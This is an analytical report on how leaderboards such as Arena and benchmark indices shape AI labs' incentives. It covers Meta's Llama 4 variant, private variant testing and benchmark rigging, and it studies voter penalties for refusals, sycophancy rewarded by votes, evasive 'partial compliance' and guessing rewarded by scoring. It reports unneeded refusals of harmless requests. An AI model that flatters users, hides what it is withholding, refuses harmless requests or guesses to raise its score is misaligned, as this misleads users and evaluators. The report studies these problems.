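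El and Zou's result could carry over to labs most directly, because it doesn't depend on anyone being ambitious or careless. Engineers acting in good faith could get the same side effect by training a model on users' ratings. But labs also train their models to be honest and test them before release, and El and Zou acknowledge that real users, unlike simulated ones, can check facts and penalise made-up claims. Records of real votes are needed to tell whether they do.

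Participants in all of these experiments had little to lose, since they could not lose a job, be sued or lose a customer's future business. In the decoding task, a student's profile displayed past ranks but not past cheating, so students could build a reputation for ranking high but not for cheating. At a lab, a researcher can object to a launch date in writing and a lawyer can warn that a product claim is illegal. Involving many people in a decision may catch mistakes, or it may let each person assume that someone else has checked.

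Charness and colleagues argue that if people cheat for a few cents' worth of status, they would probably cheat more for higher stakes. That is plausible if the penalties stay the same. But a lab has far more to gain from a successful release than a £2 prize, and also far more to lose from a scandal, and no experiment here varied both the reward and the penalty. The effect sizes therefore can't be used as estimates for labs, or even as upper or lower limits.

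When El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on election messages through OpenAI's service, the company's system flagged and rejected the job. They found no comparable restriction on training models to sell products or attract attention on social media.

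## How far AI labs aim at leaderboard positions

Outsiders can't run experiments on AI labs, but they can learn some of what labs do to rank well from vote records, launch announcements and Arena's rules. The best-documented case is Meta's release of its Llama 4 models in April 2025.

### Llama 4

In its launch announcement, Meta said that an "experimental chat version" of its Llama 4 Maverick model had scored 1417 on Arena, as Willison records. That score put it second, just behind Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. But the version people could download was different. Meta described the Arena version in small print as "optimized for conversationality", according to The Verge's *Meta got caught gaming AI benchmarks* (2025).

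Arena then published more than 2,000 comparisons involving the experimental version. The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reported that this version's answers were long, heavily formatted and full of emoticons. It fell from second place to fifth when Arena applied its style control, which adjusts for length and formatting. Arena also tested the downloadable version, which ranked 32nd.

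A spokesperson told The Verge that Meta experiments "with all types of custom variants". The company's head of generative AI denied a separate rumour that it had trained the models on test questions. But The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do* reports that Yann LeCun, Meta's departing chief AI scientist, told the Financial Times in January 2026 that the results "were fudged a little bit". He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks. Slashdot's *'Results Were Fudged'* quotes him as adding that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved".

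Meta advertised the chatty version's Arena score when it launched a different model, which is strong evidence that it cared about its rank. Testing the chatty version on Arena could, by itself, have been ordinary product research. There is much weaker evidence that the rank made Meta's product worse. Meta didn't release the chatty version, so tuning it for votes didn't change the model people downloaded. There is also little sign that Meta rushed the launch to improve its rank. The Verge cites a report that the company had repeatedly postponed the launch because the model fell short of internal expectations.

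### Testing many versions and publishing the best

Maverick's experimental version was one of many that Meta tried. *The Leaderboard Illusion* examined data on 2 million votes and 243 models from 42 providers between January 2024 and April 2025. Some of the researchers work at Cohere, a lab that competes on Arena. They also collected 5,800 comparisons from Arena in early 2025 to look for unreleased models, and found 27 from Meta in the run-up to Llama 4, 10 from Google, one from the small startup Reka, and none from academic labs. Meta had another 16 on Arena's separate ranking for images, for a total of 43.

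Publishing only the best of several tries inflates a rating, because each variant's score is partly luck. Suppose a lab enters 27 equally good variants, and each gets 1,000 votes against opponents of similar strength. The standard error of each rating is then about 11 points. The highest of 27 independent ratings will on average be about two standard errors too high, so the lab could expect to publish a rating about 22 points above the true one. Near the top of the table, 22 points can move a model up many places. In early 2026 the first-ranked model won 58% of its comparisons with the twentieth, which corresponds to a gap of only 56 points.

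*The Leaderboard Illusion* simulates this effect but gives two conflicting results. In its summary, testing 10 variants adds about 100 points to the best score, while in the main text, testing 20 adds about 50. The simulated variants' scores must have had different spreads in the two cases. The best of 10 draws from a bell curve is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 20 is 1.87, so the first result implies a standard deviation of 65 points and the second implies 27.

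LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* makes a similar objection, pointing out that the researchers chose the spread, which determines the size of the gain. LMArena estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 variants and 3,000 votes, shrinking to zero as new votes arrive. Luck alone could plausibly produce a gain of that size, since the same rough calculation as above gives 14 points.

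However, variants also differ in ways that voters like or dislike, and new votes won't remove that part of the gain. Arena considers this a benefit, arguing that a good benchmark should help labs find their best models. But if voters prefer a more flattering variant, testing 27 versions and releasing the favourite is an efficient way to select for flattery.

Variants of one model also tend to resemble each other, so testing them gives a lab fewer chances of a lucky score than testing the same number of independent models would. Yang and Chen (2026), in *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?*, calculate that 27 related variants need the same statistical correction as 5 to 19 independent ones, depending on how alike they are. They also checked 394 pairs of neighbouring models on the Open LLM Leaderboard, which ranks models by test scores. In 391 pairs, the score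 gap was too small to rule out chance, even before allowing for hidden variants.

*The Leaderboard Illusion* also tested multiple entries on Arena itself. Two identical copies of a small Cohere model scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them. Arena correctly replied that the margins of error for the identical copies overlapped. But its table still placed four models between them, so a lab that could withdraw the lower-scoring copy would have gained those places without improving its model.

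### Learning from the votes

Labs whose models appear on Arena can also learn what its visitors ask. *The Leaderboard Illusion* estimated that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open-weight models, which anyone can download, together received 29.7%. Arena disputed the figures on open models and put their share at 40.9%. Most of the difference arises because the paper counts fully open-source models separately, at 8.9%. Adding the two groups gives 38.6%.

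Some of the imbalance arose because Arena showed certain models more often. A single OpenAI or Google model took part in up to 34% of a day's comparisons, while the highest daily figure for Reka was 3.3%. Arena said it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience.

To find out how much Arena data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small model with different proportions of it in the training data. They compared the copies' answers with those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on 500 difficult Arena prompts, using GPT-4o as the judge. They also tested the copies on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in 57 subjects.

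| Share of Arena data in training | Win rate on Arena prompts | MMLU score |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 23.5% | 66.5% |
| 30% | 42.7% | 64.4% |
| 70% | 49.9% | 65.9% |

In one experiment, training a model on Arena data doubled its win rate without improving its general knowledge. Arena objected that the experiment used no human votes. A single AI judge picked the winners, and the gain may well be smaller with real visitors. Training on past prompts could still help with real visitors, though, because 7.3% of the prompts from December 2024 appeared again word for word in January. The experiment shows that a lab could benefit from training for Arena, but it can't show which labs did so.

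### Arena's changes to its rules

Arena denied favouring large labs and said that any provider could test as many variants as it had capacity for. It promised to mark a score as provisional if a lab had tested more than 10 variants at once. The "preliminary" tag it introduced in September 2025 goes further. According to Arena's changelog, it applies no matter how many variants a lab has tested. Labs also can't pause or stop testing of a model that is already public.

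*The Leaderboard Illusion* proposed two stronger measures: a fixed limit on private variants and publication of every score. Arena's April 2026 rules include neither. Private testing has become routine, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on Arena under the codename "summit" before releasing it, according to SiliconANGLE (2026).

The rules do address the Llama 4 problem by requiring a model listed before release to be identical to the released one. Scores now reflect the released model more accurately, but a lab can no longer enter a chatty version on Arena and give its users a different one, as Meta did. If it wants the votes a chatty model can win, it has to release that model. A smaller gap remains because labs may choose the system prompt used on Arena (the standing instructions that shape a model's answers), so an identical model could behave differently in the lab's own app.

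### Ranking rules that resist manipulation

A lab can benefit from extra entries even without private testing. *Strategic Candidacy in Generative AI Arenas* (Hays, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves that Arena's ranking method can reward a lab for publicly entering several copies of one model. Each copy receives its own random set of votes, which gives the lab another chance at a high score. A copy also adds comparisons that can raise or lower the original's score, but this effect is small.

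The proposed remedy, You-Rank-We-Rank, requires each lab to rank its own models. If the votes contradict the lab's order, the models involved all get the lowest of their scores. Suppose a lab enters two copies of a model whose true rating is 1450, and by luck the first scores 1440 and the second 1460. The current method would list the lab's best entry at 1460. Under You-Rank-We-Rank, both copies would get 1440 if the lab had ranked the first higher. If it had ranked the second higher, it would keep the 1460, but it would be relying on the luck of one entry, as it would without a copy. The upper limit on any remaining advantage is proportional to one over the square root of the number of votes per pair, so four times as many votes would halve it. The method doesn't address variants that a lab tests privately and never enters.

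Rankings based on test scores are vulnerable in a different way, because a lab can train its model on the tests. *How Hard Is It to Rig a Benchmark?* calculates how many tests a model would have to be trained on to come first. On BIG-Bench Hard, a set of 24 reasoning tasks with results for 4,507 models, the median model would have to be trained on 22 tasks if models were ranked by mean win rate, 13 if they were ranked by average score, and 12 if they were ranked by median score. On MMLU, which has 57 subjects, the figures were 44.5 for mean win rate and 16 for average score.

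Average scores are easier to rig than win rates because one large improvement can make up for many ordinary results. A model that jumps from 25% to 100% on one of ten tests adds 7.5 points to its average. In a ranking by win rate, that jump counts for no more than narrowly beating the best rival on the same test. The Artificial Analysis index is a weighted average, so it is the more vulnerable kind. The paper also proves that finding the set of tests that takes the least effort to train on is NP-hard under mean win rate, which means that no known method is fast in every case. But this offers little protection to an index with nine tests, because a lab could check all 512 combinations.

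### Whether labs improve where they trail

Manipulation is only one way to pursue a rank. A lab could also improve its models honestly, but choose what to improve by looking at the table. Raman and colleagues describe this as a game in which each lab divides its investment among categories such as coding and maths. Lab $i$ tries to maximise

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{j \neq i}\sum_k w_k\,\sigma(\theta_{ik} - \theta_{jk}) - \text{cost of investment}$$

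$N$ is the number of labs, $\theta_{ik}$ is lab $i$'s strength in category $k$, and $w_k$ is the category's weight (the weights add up to 1). The S-shaped curve $\sigma$ turns a difference in strength into a chance of winning. The formula gives the lab's average win rate over all its rivals, minus what it spends.

In this game, labs with similar methods end up with similar models, while labs with different talents can specialise. In one example, each of two labs is four times as productive in one category as in the other, and each invests only in its stronger category. A lab that is far behind gains less win rate from a small improvement than one that is level with its rivals, because the win-rate curve is flatter there. Catching up can still be worthwhile because it takes less effort, as the trailing lab still has easy improvements that the leader has already used up. Labs have no reason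 to invest in a category with zero weight, however much users would benefit.

Raman and colleagues then looked for similar patterns in Arena's ratings of 422 models from 59 organisations between March 2024 and September 2026. They used the eight of Arena's 28 categories that were available throughout. For the 12 labs with enough releases, they compared each lab's gap to its best rival in a category with how much the lab's next release improved in that category. They adjusted for each lab's usual progress in each category and each category's general progress in each quarter.

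A gap that was 10 points larger predicted 4.8 points more improvement (95% confidence interval roughly 2.5 to 7.1). The relationship was positive for 10 of the 12 labs. Some of it could be due to chance, because a category with an unusually low score tends to recover anyway, but Raman and colleagues found that noise in the ratings alone didn't explain it.

This would be expected if labs used the table to decide what to fix, but also if they never looked at it and simply worked on their models' weaknesses. Labs improved most where their own models were weak, and not particularly where a rival was unusually strong, even though both kinds of gap reduce the win rate equally in the game. This favours the second explanation.

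The top labs' scores have also moved much closer together. From July 2024 to September 2026, the top model's lead over the 10th-ranked model shrank by 53%, over the 20th by 61% and over the 50th by 66%. The number of labs within 100 points of the top model rose 2.4-fold. But the labs' models didn't all develop the same strengths. For example, Anthropic's models stayed relatively weak in the English category, while Cohere's stayed relatively strong in creative writing.

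The eight categories are coding, maths, hard prompts, instruction following, creative writing, longer queries, conversations with several turns, and English. None of them measures conduct, so the data can't show whether a lab that caught up in coding neglected honesty to do it. Raman and colleagues also warn that their results don't establish that evaluation caused any of these patterns, because competition and model development influence each other.

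### What a rank is worth

The same study compares Arena ratings with traffic on OpenRouter, a service that gives software developers access to many labs' models. Among the models that Raman and colleagues could match between the two, those within 150 points of the leader accounted for 70% of the text processed. Customers clearly favour models near the top, but 150 points is a wide band, since the leader would beat a model 150 points below it only 70% of the time. Use also became more spread out across labs between January 2025 and August 2026, as the effective number of labs, which is four when four labs have equal shares, rose 2.7-fold.

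Labs in second or tenth place still have customers, at least on OpenRouter, which handles only part of AI use and sometimes chooses the model automatically. These figures can't show how much moving up one place is worth, because a better model gains both votes and customers. Temple's false data changed its business school's rank without changing the school's quality, but Raman and colleagues had no such case for AI.

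There is less evidence about investors. Hays and colleagues cite signs that investors, consumers and technology companies treat Arena's rankings as credible, but don't estimate how much money a lab gains from its rank. Labs including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely quote their Arena ranks when they launch models, according to The Next Web (2026), which suggests that they expect the ranks to impress people. Traders on prediction markets such as Polymarket also bet on which company will lead Arena's table on a given date. These bets don't earn the labs money, but they give outsiders a reason to try to manipulate the votes.

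### Arena's income from the labs it ranks

Arena started selling evaluations in September 2025. LMArena announced that by December its sales were running at more than $30 million a year, and by June 2026 they had reached $100 million a year. *短短10个月几乎翻倍，AI模型评测平台Arena估值升至31亿美元* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家, reports that investors valued Arena at $1.7 billion in January 2026 and $3.1 billion in October.

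Arena's customers include OpenAI, Google, xAI and Microsoft, according to Roof and Drew, in *AI Evaluation Startup LMArena Valued at $1.7 Billion in New Funding Round*. Arena wants to be the industry's neutral judge, but it also ranks the models of all four companies. This conflict of interest could make it reluctant to limit private testing or penalise a large customer. But labs would have little use for its evaluations if people stopped trusting the rankings. There is no evidence that paying Arena raises a lab's rank. Outsiders can check its calculations because the code is public, but Arena releases only a fraction of the votes.

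### Ranks and revenue

Labs may now care more about revenue, especially from business customers, than about leaderboard rank. IT之家 reports that businesses are no longer satisfied with standard test scores and want to know which model suits their own work. Popularity with customers has not always matched rank. In April 2025 Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet were widely used, but The Decoder found them below the older Qwen 2.5 on Arena. In August 2025 OpenAI released open-weight models that had no chance of topping the main leaderboard, although Hays and colleagues suggest that labs also compete to be first within a class, such as open-weight models.

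Labs pay Arena for detailed measurements of how well their models serve users in fields such as law, medicine and software. That fits this view too, although the same measurements would help a lab that wanted to raise its leaderboard position.

However, a lab that wants revenue also has some reason to care about rank. A company that runs its own trials still has to choose which three or four models to try, and a public ranking is an easy way to choose them. If most business customers use rankings this way, a lab has a strong reason to stay near the top but much less reason to compete for first place.

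## Whether users' votes and test scores reward bad conduct

A lab that wants to stay near the top of a leaderboard has to give voters or test markers what they reward. If they reward good conduct, competing for rank could improve how models behave. Researchers can check what voters reward because Arena has released samples of conversations with the votes on them. They have mostly studied refusals and sycophancy.

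### What a refusal costs

Pasch (2025), in *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction*, analysed 49,938 Arena comparisons in which the visitor typed one prompt and voted on the two answers. Pasch labelled 3,500 answers by hand and trained a small language model on them to label the rest. The model matched Pasch's labels on 88% of the answers held back for testing.

An ethical refusal cites safety, law or decency, or declines without explanation a request such as one for help hacking a computer. A technical refusal cites a lack of information or ability, for example that the model can't look up today's gold price. A response with a disclaimer raises the same kind of concern but still attempts the task.

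| Type of answer | Share of all answers | Won | Lost | Tied | Won against an ordinary answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.2% | 36% | 33% | 31% | – |
| Ethical disclaimer | 1.2% | 38% | 34% | 28% | 27% |
| Technical disclaimer | 5.7% | 30% | 39% | 31% | 25% |
| Technical refusal | 3.2% | 16% | 46% | 39% | 13% |
| Ethical refusal | 2.7% | 8% | 51% | 41% | 4% |

Models that refuse often might also be worse in other ways, so Pasch adjusted for which models were competing, how long their answers were and how closely the answers matched the prompt. An ethical refusal still lowered the chance of winning by about 37 percentage points and raised the chance of losing by 32. If a tie counts as half a win, as it does on Arena, the win rate fell by about 35 points.

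That penalty is heavy, but it applies to few conversations. Suppose a model refuses 5% of prompts on ethical grounds and its lab retrains it to refuse only 2%. Its average win rate would rise by 3% of 35 points, or about one percentage point. Between evenly matched models, that equals about seven rating points. In early 2026, when 56 points separated first place on Arena from twentieth, gaining seven points would have moved a model up two or three places on average.

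Voters were right to mark down some of those refusals, which failed users without protecting anyone. Pasch ran the refused prompts through OpenAI's moderation tool, which flags material such as hate speech, violence and requests for help with crime, and it flagged only 30% of them. The others included requests for light-hearted jokes and for ways to cheat at video games.

But voters also marked down refusals of the flagged prompts. These won 11% of the time and lost 43%, compared with 7% and 55% for refusals of unflagged prompts. Voters evidently make some allowance for a harmful request, though far too little to make refusing it pay. (Pasch also gives results by topic, but they are identical for sexual and violent prompts, which may be a copying error.)

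This isn't surprising, because the people who make the requests also vote on the answers. Someone who asks for help forging a prescription judges the refusal, and the pharmacist the forgery would deceive has no vote.

### Softer refusals

The wording of a refusal also affects how users vote. Ethical refusals that were one standard deviation longer had a win rate 9 percentage points higher, and those one standard deviation more similar to the prompt had a win rate 1.6 points higher. A model that explains itself or suggests an alternative therefore probably loses fewer votes than one that only apologises. For technical refusals, length made no significant difference.

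Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested wording in an experiment with 480 people in the United States. Participants received a request and a motive for making it. One request was for classic jokes, either for a coffee-table book or to rework into something offensive. They then read a reply of one of five kinds and rated it:

- a flat refusal
- a refusal with reasons
- a refusal that offered related information instead
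- partial compliance, which gave general information without the details that would make it usable
- full compliance

Participants liked full compliance best, even when they played someone with a malicious motive. Partial compliance came next, and compared with full compliance it lowered ratings such as helpfulness and satisfaction less than half as much as a flat refusal did.

Partial compliance seems to let a lab keep its safeguards and lose fewer votes, but it is less honest than a refusal with reasons, which participants liked less. Zheng and colleagues define partial compliance as a reply that seems cooperative but is "deliberately vague, ambiguous, or incomplete", and it never tells the user that the model is holding something back. A student with a legitimate question about a poison could conclude that nothing more is known. If labs adapted their refusals to please voters, an outsider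 counting open refusals would find fewer, and could easily mistake the evasive answers that replaced them for better judgement.

However, ordinary training wouldn't necessarily lead labs to partial compliance. Many labs use reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training. Zheng and colleagues tested six reward models and found that they often ranked partial compliance below the other kinds of refusal. The nine language models in the study also rarely used partial compliance.

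### Refusals and market share

Losing votes would matter less to a lab if it kept its customers. Kireyev and Vitorino (2025), in *User preferences for large language model refusals*, used Arena data to build a statistical model of whether a user makes a safe or a risky request and which answer the user then prefers. They found that proprietary models refuse more often than open-source ones but still hold larger market shares because their answers are better. The proprietary labs' strict moderation lets weaker open-source models compete for the risky requests. If every model followed the same moderation policy, the proprietary labs' share could grow.

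These market shares come from a model of choices by Arena users, who pay nothing and see two answers at once. Businesses that buy AI models may well prefer a cautious one. Still, the result suggests that labs that are behind are most tempted to refuse less. They have few other ways to win users from the lab with the best answers, which can tolerate losing some risky requests.

### Votes for agreement

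Sycophancy is harder to count than refusal, because agreeing with a user who is right isn't sycophancy. Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) dealt with this in *From Preference Data to Personalization* by judging the user's claim as well as the answer. They did the research at Meta, which competes on Arena and so has a stake in what people conclude about users' votes.

The analysis covered 12,759 Arena comparisons in which the user had made at least one claim. An AI grader scored how far each answer agreed with the user, from 0 (strong challenge) to 6 (explicit endorsement), and gave the claim a label such as valid, contested or invalid. In separate checks, the grader matched human experts' verdicts about 92% of the time on whether agreeing with the user was inappropriate.

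When one answer agreed with the user more than the other, voters chose it 59% of the time. Voters chose the more agreeable answer in 28.4% of all comparisons and the less agreeable one in 19.8%. In the rest, the two answers agreed with the user equally.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues ran the same analysis on two other datasets. In Anthropic's HH-RLHF, paid workers picked the more helpful answer. In Community Alignment, people in five countries compared four answers at a time for a project on how values differ.

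| Kind of claim by the user | Arena | HH-RLHF | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +8.6 | +10.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid, about facts | +14.2 | +14.5 | +4.1 |
| Contested, about morals or relationships | +19.6 | +14.7 | +3.3 |
| Invalid, about morals or relationships | +23.4 | +3.4 | −2.3 |

They conclude that people's preference for agreement is weak and strongest where agreement is often appropriate. This fairly summarizes the three datasets together but fits Arena poorly. Among the kinds of claim they list for Arena, the gap is widest for invalid claims about morals or relationships, such as a user insisting that it was fine to read a partner's private messages. Arena's gap was also wider when a lot was at stake (16.3 points) than when little was (7.8 points).

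The figure of 23.4 is imprecise. Bhattacharjee and colleagues list only groups with more than 100 comparisons, and if this group had only slightly more than that, the margin of error would be about 13 points either way. On a second measure, the answers Arena users preferred were only slightly more likely than the others to count as inappropriate agreement. The two answers in an Arena comparison also usually come from different models, so the more agreeable one may have won because it was better written.

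The contrast with Community Alignment suggests that people don't always vote for flattery. The instructions may explain the difference, since Arena lets visitors judge by any standard, while Community Alignment's participants may have been thinking more explicitly about values. But the participants, prompts and answers also differed, so the comparison can't show how much Arena's votes would change if it reworded its question.

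*ELEPHANT* (Cheng, Yu and colleagues, 2026), a third study, found similarly small preferences. It compared pairs of answers, one preferred and one rejected, to 1,445 requests for advice from three datasets, one of them from LMSYS, the group that started Arena. Preferred answers were more likely than rejected ones to validate the user's feelings (38% against 33%) and to avoid giving direct guidance (58% against 54%). They were no more likely to accept a doubtful premise in the question (18% against 19%).

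These gaps are much smaller than the difference between models and people. On everyday requests for advice, the 11 models that *ELEPHANT* tested validated the user 72% of the time, compared with 22% for human advisers. Models also accepted the user's framing 28 percentage points more often than people did, although this was not rewarded in the preference data. Training can amplify a small preference, but the models' tendency to accept the user's framing must come mainly from something else.

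### Liking advice that flatters

Experiments can separate the effect of flattery from that of an answer's other qualities, which records of votes can't do. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2026) reports three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two of them, participants imagined being in a dispute where an online community had judged them to be in the wrong, and read a reply that either took their side or didn't. In the third, 800 people discussed a real conflict from their lives with an AI model over eight turns. The researchers randomly assigned each person either a sycophantic model or one that expressed disapproval of what they had done.

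People rated the quality of the flattering replies 9% to 15% higher. They also trusted the flattering model more and were 13% more inclined to use it again. But it did them some harm. After the live chat, those who had talked to it felt 25% more strongly that they were in the right and were 10% less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship. These effects were larger in the imagined disputes.

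Participants got one kind of model or the other at random, so the flattery itself must have raised the ratings. They often described the sycophantic model as objective or fair, which helps explain why users don't correct for the flattery. In one experiment, Cheng and colleagues wrote half of the replies in a warm, human-like tone and half in a neutral one, and the tone made no significant difference to how strongly people felt they were in the right. Arena's style control is therefore unlikely to remove the advantage of flattery.

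But each participant in the experiments saw only one kind of reply. An Arena voter may see flattery next to an honest objection, which could make the flattery look insincere. The experiments also had no neutral reply to compare with approval and disapproval, so some of the difference in ratings may come from a dislike of criticism. Arena's gap of 23.4 points for invalid moral claims suggests that voters still like flattery and dislike criticism when they see both answers.

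### Whether preferences are the main cause

Even if voters reward flattery, the flattery in today's models could come from somewhere else. Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) make the best case for this in *Don't Blame The Preferences*. They used three small open models whose developers had published a copy after each stage of training: the base model, the model after training on example answers, the model after training on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, and the final version. They gave each copy three tests. SycEval measures how often a model abandons a correct answer when the user pushes back. The Perez test measures how often it sides with the user's stated opinion, so 50% is neutral. The third test is based on *ELEPHANT*.

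| Test and model | Base | After example answers | After preference training | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SycEval, SmolLM3 3B | 65.9% | 53.4% | 48.0% | 42.6% |
| SycEval, OLMo 3 7B | 78.4% | 60.5% | 63.8% | 67.9% |
| SycEval, Tülu 3 8B | 59.0% | 50.9% | 45.1% | 45.7% |
| Perez, SmolLM3 3B | 71.4% | 91.8% | 91.8% | 91.7% |
| Perez, OLMo 3 7B | 71.6% | 79.6% | 81.8% | 93.5% |
| Perez, Tülu 3 8B | 72.1% | 84.8% | 92.0% | 93.5% |
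| ELEPHANT, SmolLM3 3B | 41.2% | 76.6% | 74.2% | 74.5% |
| ELEPHANT, OLMo 3 7B | 52.9% | 83.9% | 87.9% | 86.8% |
| ELEPHANT, Tülu 3 8B | 47.5% | 74.5% | 73.7% | 74.0% |

Preference training raised the score in only four of the nine cases, by 4.2 percentage points on average. On the *ELEPHANT* test, the base models already scored more than half as high as the final versions, and the largest single increase generally came when the developers trained the model on example answers. Yang and colleagues also found a direction in each model's internal activity that goes with sycophancy, and measured how strongly each training dataset triggered it. For all three models, the four datasets that triggered it most consisted of example answers. The developers had also used 7 to 43 times as many example answers as preference pairs.

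This is good evidence against the idea that models start out honest and learn to flatter from users' votes. It also means that a lab could ignore Arena and still release a sycophantic model if it was careless about its example answers.

Users' votes may still encourage flattery. By the same internal measure, preferred answers were more sycophantic than rejected ones for all three models, so the preference data did favour flattery, even if training on it often had little effect. Larger models, which had already learned from people's preferences, wrote many of the example answers, so some of the flattery in those examples may have come from preferences too. Yang and colleagues had no way to trace it.

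The study also examines how three existing models came to behave as they do, whereas rank pressure affects what a lab does next. A lab that tries out variants on Arena and releases the most popular one will tend to pick a flattering model, whichever stage of training made it flattering. Yang and colleagues did not test how labs make that choice. Some labs also train directly on feedback from their own users, which is another way for voters' tastes to influence a model.

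### Marks for guessing

The way multiple-choice exams are marked can also reward bad conduct, as Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most tests give one mark for a right answer and none for a wrong answer or "I don't know". Under that rule, a model can expect a better score from guessing than from admitting ignorance, because a guess might earn a mark and can't lose one.

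Suppose a model has a 20% chance of guessing right. With no penalty for errors, a guess earns 0.2 marks on average and "I don't know" earns zero. If each error costs $c$ marks, the guess earns

$$0.2 \times 1 - 0.8 \times c$$

In this case, guessing raises the expected score as long as the penalty for an error, $c$, is less than a quarter of a mark. More generally, if the examiner wants answers only when the model is at least $t$ sure, the penalty should be $t/(1-t)$. That is one mark for a threshold of 50%, three for 75% and nine for 90%.

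Kalai and colleagues propose stating the penalty for a wrong answer in the test instructions, so that the model can answer only when the risk is worth taking. They want the best-known tests to change their scoring in this way, because adding a few honesty tests would do little while the others still rewarded guessing. Without this change, a model that always guesses will outrank one that has the same knowledge but answers "I don't know" when unsure.

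The Artificial Analysis index already penalises some wrong answers. It gives 10% of its weight to accuracy on the AA-Omniscience test and 5% to avoiding invented answers on the same test. For the second part, the company takes the questions a model didn't get right and measures how often it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer.

A model that knows the answers to 50 of 100 questions and says "I don't know" to the rest would earn 5 points for accuracy and the full 5 for avoiding invented answers. If it guesses at one more question and is right, its accuracy rises to 51%, which adds 0.1 points. If it is wrong, it has invented an answer to one of the 50 questions it didn't get right, or 2%, and loses 0.1 points. Because the gain and loss are equal, a guess is worth making only if it is more likely to be right than wrong. If the model guessed at all 50 with a 20% chance of being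 right each time, it would get about ten more right, but its total would fall from 10 points to about 6.

So a component worth only 5% of the index can be enough to make guessing on this test counterproductive. Guessing still helps on HLE-Diamond, which has a weight of 10% and counts right answers. A model that guessed at half of its questions, with the same 20% chance of being right, would gain a point on the index. If a model had to treat every question the same way, its lab would get a higher index score by training it not to guess. But the lab could score higher still by training the model to guess on exam problems and not on short factual questions.

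Arena's default ranking has no such penalty. A voter who recognises an invented court case can vote against the answer, but to anyone else the answer looks good. The model could instead admit that it lacks the information, but in Pasch's data, technical refusals, a category that includes such admissions, won only 13% of the time against ordinary answers. Pasch didn't check whether those ordinary answers were true, but some surely were, and voters were right to prefer those.

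Open-ended tests carry another risk because an AI model often marks them, and someone has to tell it what to look for. Bhattacharjee and colleagues picked 20 admirable qualities, such as empathy and supportiveness, that seemed likely to make an AI judge favour agreement. They trained a small model with judges that either emphasised or played down each quality. Emphasising a quality rather than playing it down raised inappropriate agreement by about 3 percentage points. Qualities chosen at random raised it in some cases and lowered it in others. Because the researchers chose the 20 qualities to produce this effect, the study shows that marking instructions can encourage inappropriate agreement but gives little evidence of how often they do.

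### Conduct that ranks penalise, ignore and reward

The evidence differs by type of conduct and by type of leaderboard:

| Conduct | Users' votes on Arena | Test batteries |
|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmful request | Penalised | Mostly ignored |
| Helping with a harmless request that looks risky | Rewarded | Rewarded if it is part of a task |
| Admitting ignorance | Usually penalised | No better than an error under right-or-wrong marking; rewarded by AA-Omniscience |
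| Challenging a user who is in the wrong | Probably penalised | Mostly ignored |
| Staying within permissions as an agent | Rewarded if the user notices a breach | Rewarded in AutomationBench-AA, mostly ignored elsewhere |

The evidence is strongest for refusals, where the penalty is large and remains after adjusting for the models involved. The evidence is more mixed for replies that challenge the user, because the vote data show a modest preference for agreement overall and the experiments didn't show people the agreeing and challenging replies together.

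When users vote against good conduct, a lab can only accept the lower score or find a form of the same conduct that users dislike less, such as a refusal that includes an explanation.

Neither kind of leaderboard measures how long a lab spent testing a model for dangerous abilities before release. A lab that cut this testing from six weeks to one would rank no lower and could enter the rankings five weeks sooner.

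## Release decisions in which competition played a part

Labs rarely publish what their managers knew and wanted when they set a release date, so it is hard to tell whether any lab has made such a trade. Outsiders have to rely on a few accounts that labs wrote after something went wrong, leaked memos, and what staff have told journalists. In most of this material people talk about rivals, growth or users, and seldom about leaderboards.

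### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented case is an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. OpenAI briefly explained what went wrong in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, then gave a longer account in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). At the time, 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, and OpenAI had made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness within a year.

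Part of each update is reinforcement learning, in which OpenAI's systems rate the model's answers. Each rating combines several reward signals, such as whether the answer is correct, whether it is safe and whether users like it. In April OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT.

A new signal can change what the model learns even if the old ones stay the same. Suppose the old signals together give a candid answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.5, while users' clicks give the candid answer 0.5 and the flattering one 0.9. If clicks have a weight of $u$ and the old signals have the rest, the totals are

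$$\text{candid} = 0.8 - 0.3u \qquad\qquad \text{flattering} = 0.5 + 0.4u$$

When clicks have a weight of 0.2, the candid answer scores 0.74 and the flattering answer 0.58. Raising the weight to 0.5 puts the flattering answer ahead, 0.70 to 0.65. The scores are equal at a weight of about 0.43, and above that, training teaches the model to flatter.

OpenAI hasn't published its real weights, but its explanation is similar. It believes the changes in the update together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. These changes involved the thumbs signal, memory and fresher data, and each had looked beneficial when OpenAI tested it separately.

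OpenAI's review before a launch had four parts, and none of them stopped the update:

| Part of the review | What happened with the April update |
|---|---|
| Automated tests of maths, coding, chat and personality | Results were generally good |
| Experts trying out the model by hand | Some said its behaviour felt slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy |
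| Safety tests | These mostly covered harm by malicious users, and none measured sycophancy |
| A trial with a small number of users, known as an A/B test | Users seemed to like the new version |

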